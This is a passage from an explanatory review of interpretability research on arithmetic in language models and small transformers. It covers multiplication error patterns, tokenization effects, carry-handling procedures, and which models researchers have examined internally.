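*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the long-range dependencies arise only because people write the digits in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good reason to choose a better layout, but a language model reads text in a line, so it still has to solve the problem that Bai and colleagues describe.

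### Errors in multiplication

Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits, and examined only the models' answers. They first tested whether errors cluster near carry thresholds, as Wen and colleagues had found for addition. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, Wen's formula fitted worse than a flat line ($R^2=-1.74$).

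One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are larger and more variable. When adding three numbers, the carry potential stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. Carries still affect accuracy, which was higher on problems without them.

The tens digit showed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. For 47 × 38 = 1,786, wrong answers such as 1,766 and 1,746 still have an even tens digit, while a carry that is off by one would give 1,776 or 1,796. Most of these errors therefore can't come from a carry that is off by one. Off-by-one errors were common only in the highest columns, where they made up 64% to 85% of wrong digits.

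| Model | Accuracy | Wrong tens digits that stay odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Bolton and colleagues connect the odd-even pattern to Fourier features, since a wave with period 2 could survive when the exact digit is lost. Heuristic neurons for odd and even digits would produce the same errors. The average answer from Qwen3.5-2B was only 1.1% away from the correct one, which fits a separate estimate of size. But the odd-even pattern is absent from Llama and Gemma, possibly because they make too many other mistakes. Forcing Llama to read one digit at a time didn't produce the pattern either.

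### When a number spans several tokens

A model's tokenizer determines how long numbers are split. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen, PaLM and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. GPT-style tokenizers form these groups from the left, so in 1234 + 567, 1234 becomes 123 and 4 while 567 stays whole, and the groups don't line up by place value. Grouping from the right, or splitting numbers into digits, improves accuracy.

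The link between tokenizers and circles also holds when the addition task is the same. In *Convergent Evolution*, networks that learned six-digit addition developed clear waves when they used three-digit tokens, but not when they read most six-digit numbers as single tokens. But a model that splits numbers into several tokens also needs a way to pass carries between tokens.

Carries are difficult because language models write the highest digits first. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the units. The 5 and 8 produce a carry, which raises the tens sum from 9 to 10. This produces another carry, which raises the hundreds sum from 9 to 10. A model has to work out all these carries before it writes anything.

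### An exact procedure in small networks

Quirke, Neo and Barez found an exact solution in small networks trained only on arithmetic (*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, 2024). They trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers and about 10 million parameters, on numbers with 5 to 15 digits, and 29 of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

The procedure classifies each column before it knows the carry from the right. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. A total of 9 is uncertain, because it produces a carry only if it receives one. The network then resolves each uncertain column by looking further to the right:

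| Column of 555 + 448 | Digits add up to | Initial verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |
| Units | 13 | Carry | Carry |

Subtraction works the same way, with borrowing instead of carrying. A column has to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one and doesn't if it is larger. If the two are equal, the digits alone don't determine whether it borrows. Whether the highest column ends up borrowing also determines whether the answer is negative. If it is, the network subtracts the upper digit from the lower one in every column.

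All 27 accurate networks that could add, including those that could also subtract, contained components for every step of this procedure, although different networks used different heads. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy on addition, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead.

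Networks that learned both addition and subtraction used many of the same components for both. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition network into a larger one and trained it mostly on subtraction. In one such network, 42 of the 48 inherited components still helped with addition, and 40 also helped with subtractions that have a positive answer. This resembles the overlap between operations in Llama, but here the researchers also know what the shared components do. They identified fewer of the components needed for subtraction. In the network for six-digit numbers, the identified components initially preserved about half the accuracy or less, until the researchers added about ten attention heads that had seemed unimportant because they could substitute for one another.

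The network learned the exact method after the researchers altered 60% of its training problems to include more difficult cases, such as long cascades of carries, which are otherwise rare. An earlier one-layer network, which could not handle cascades, got 99% of its sums right but answered 901 to 555 + 446. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models use the same method.

Knowing that a network uses a digit-and-carry algorithm doesn't settle how it adds two single digits. The algorithm requires that sum in every column, and the network could get it from a lookup table or by adding angles on a circle.

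### Carries in language models

Evidence for such a procedure in general language models is thin. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small transformers add the digits in their first layer and handle the carries in their second, but offers only suggestive evidence that three language models with 7 billion parameters separate the two steps in the same way. The noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B is less exact. For the hundreds column of 555 + 448, the carry potential is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, just above the threshold for a carry. With the noise they measured in sums of three ten-digit numbers, the model would get this carry wrong about 27% of the time. The procedure in Quirke's networks avoids this problem by treating a column total of 9 as uncertain until the columns to its right determine whether it carries.

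Wen and colleagues also report that the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart in Qwen's last layer, whereas they would be neighbours if the ten digits were arranged like a clock face, and suggest this is why the model rarely confuses them. They expect models with multi-digit tokens to use a similar geometry with the carry signals mixed into each token's representation, but they tested only models that write one digit at a time.

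Errors in larger models are consistent with trouble near the threshold for carrying. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column, including any carry into it, adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. These accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

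Columns that add up to 9 or 10 are exactly those whose carry potential is within 0.1 of the threshold. The two studies differ on what happens inside that range. On Wen's account, a potential of 0.99 should be much riskier than 0.91, whereas Bie and colleagues found that the errors largely fit a constant probability $p$ for every close carry. The chance of avoiding them all in a sum with $n$ close carries is then

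$$(1-p)^n$$

A random sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 close carries. If the model had a 1% error rate on each, it would complete about 83% of such sums without a close carry error. Sorting the errors by carry potential would show which description is better.

The misalignment errors seem to come from tokenization. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, while the Gemini models usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which lined up its three-digit tokens. But Bie and colleagues saw only the answers, and some of these models can reason at length before they respond, so the errors may not come from a single pass through the network.

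### Which models researchers have looked inside

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from small, openly available models. GPT-J, Pythia and the most studied Llama models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Feucht, Naganna and Arora all studied Llama models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Wen studied a Qwen model with 4 billion. Nikankin and Baeumel extended some of their neuron experiments to Llama 3-70B. *Convergent Evolution* examined the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but only its number embeddings, not the layers that calculate with them.

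Claude 3.5 Haiku is the main commercial model studied. Only its developer could trace its internal pathways, and the detailed evidence concerns addition. None of this work can establish what current frontier models can calculate, since a newer model may use other mechanisms, write out its working or run a program.
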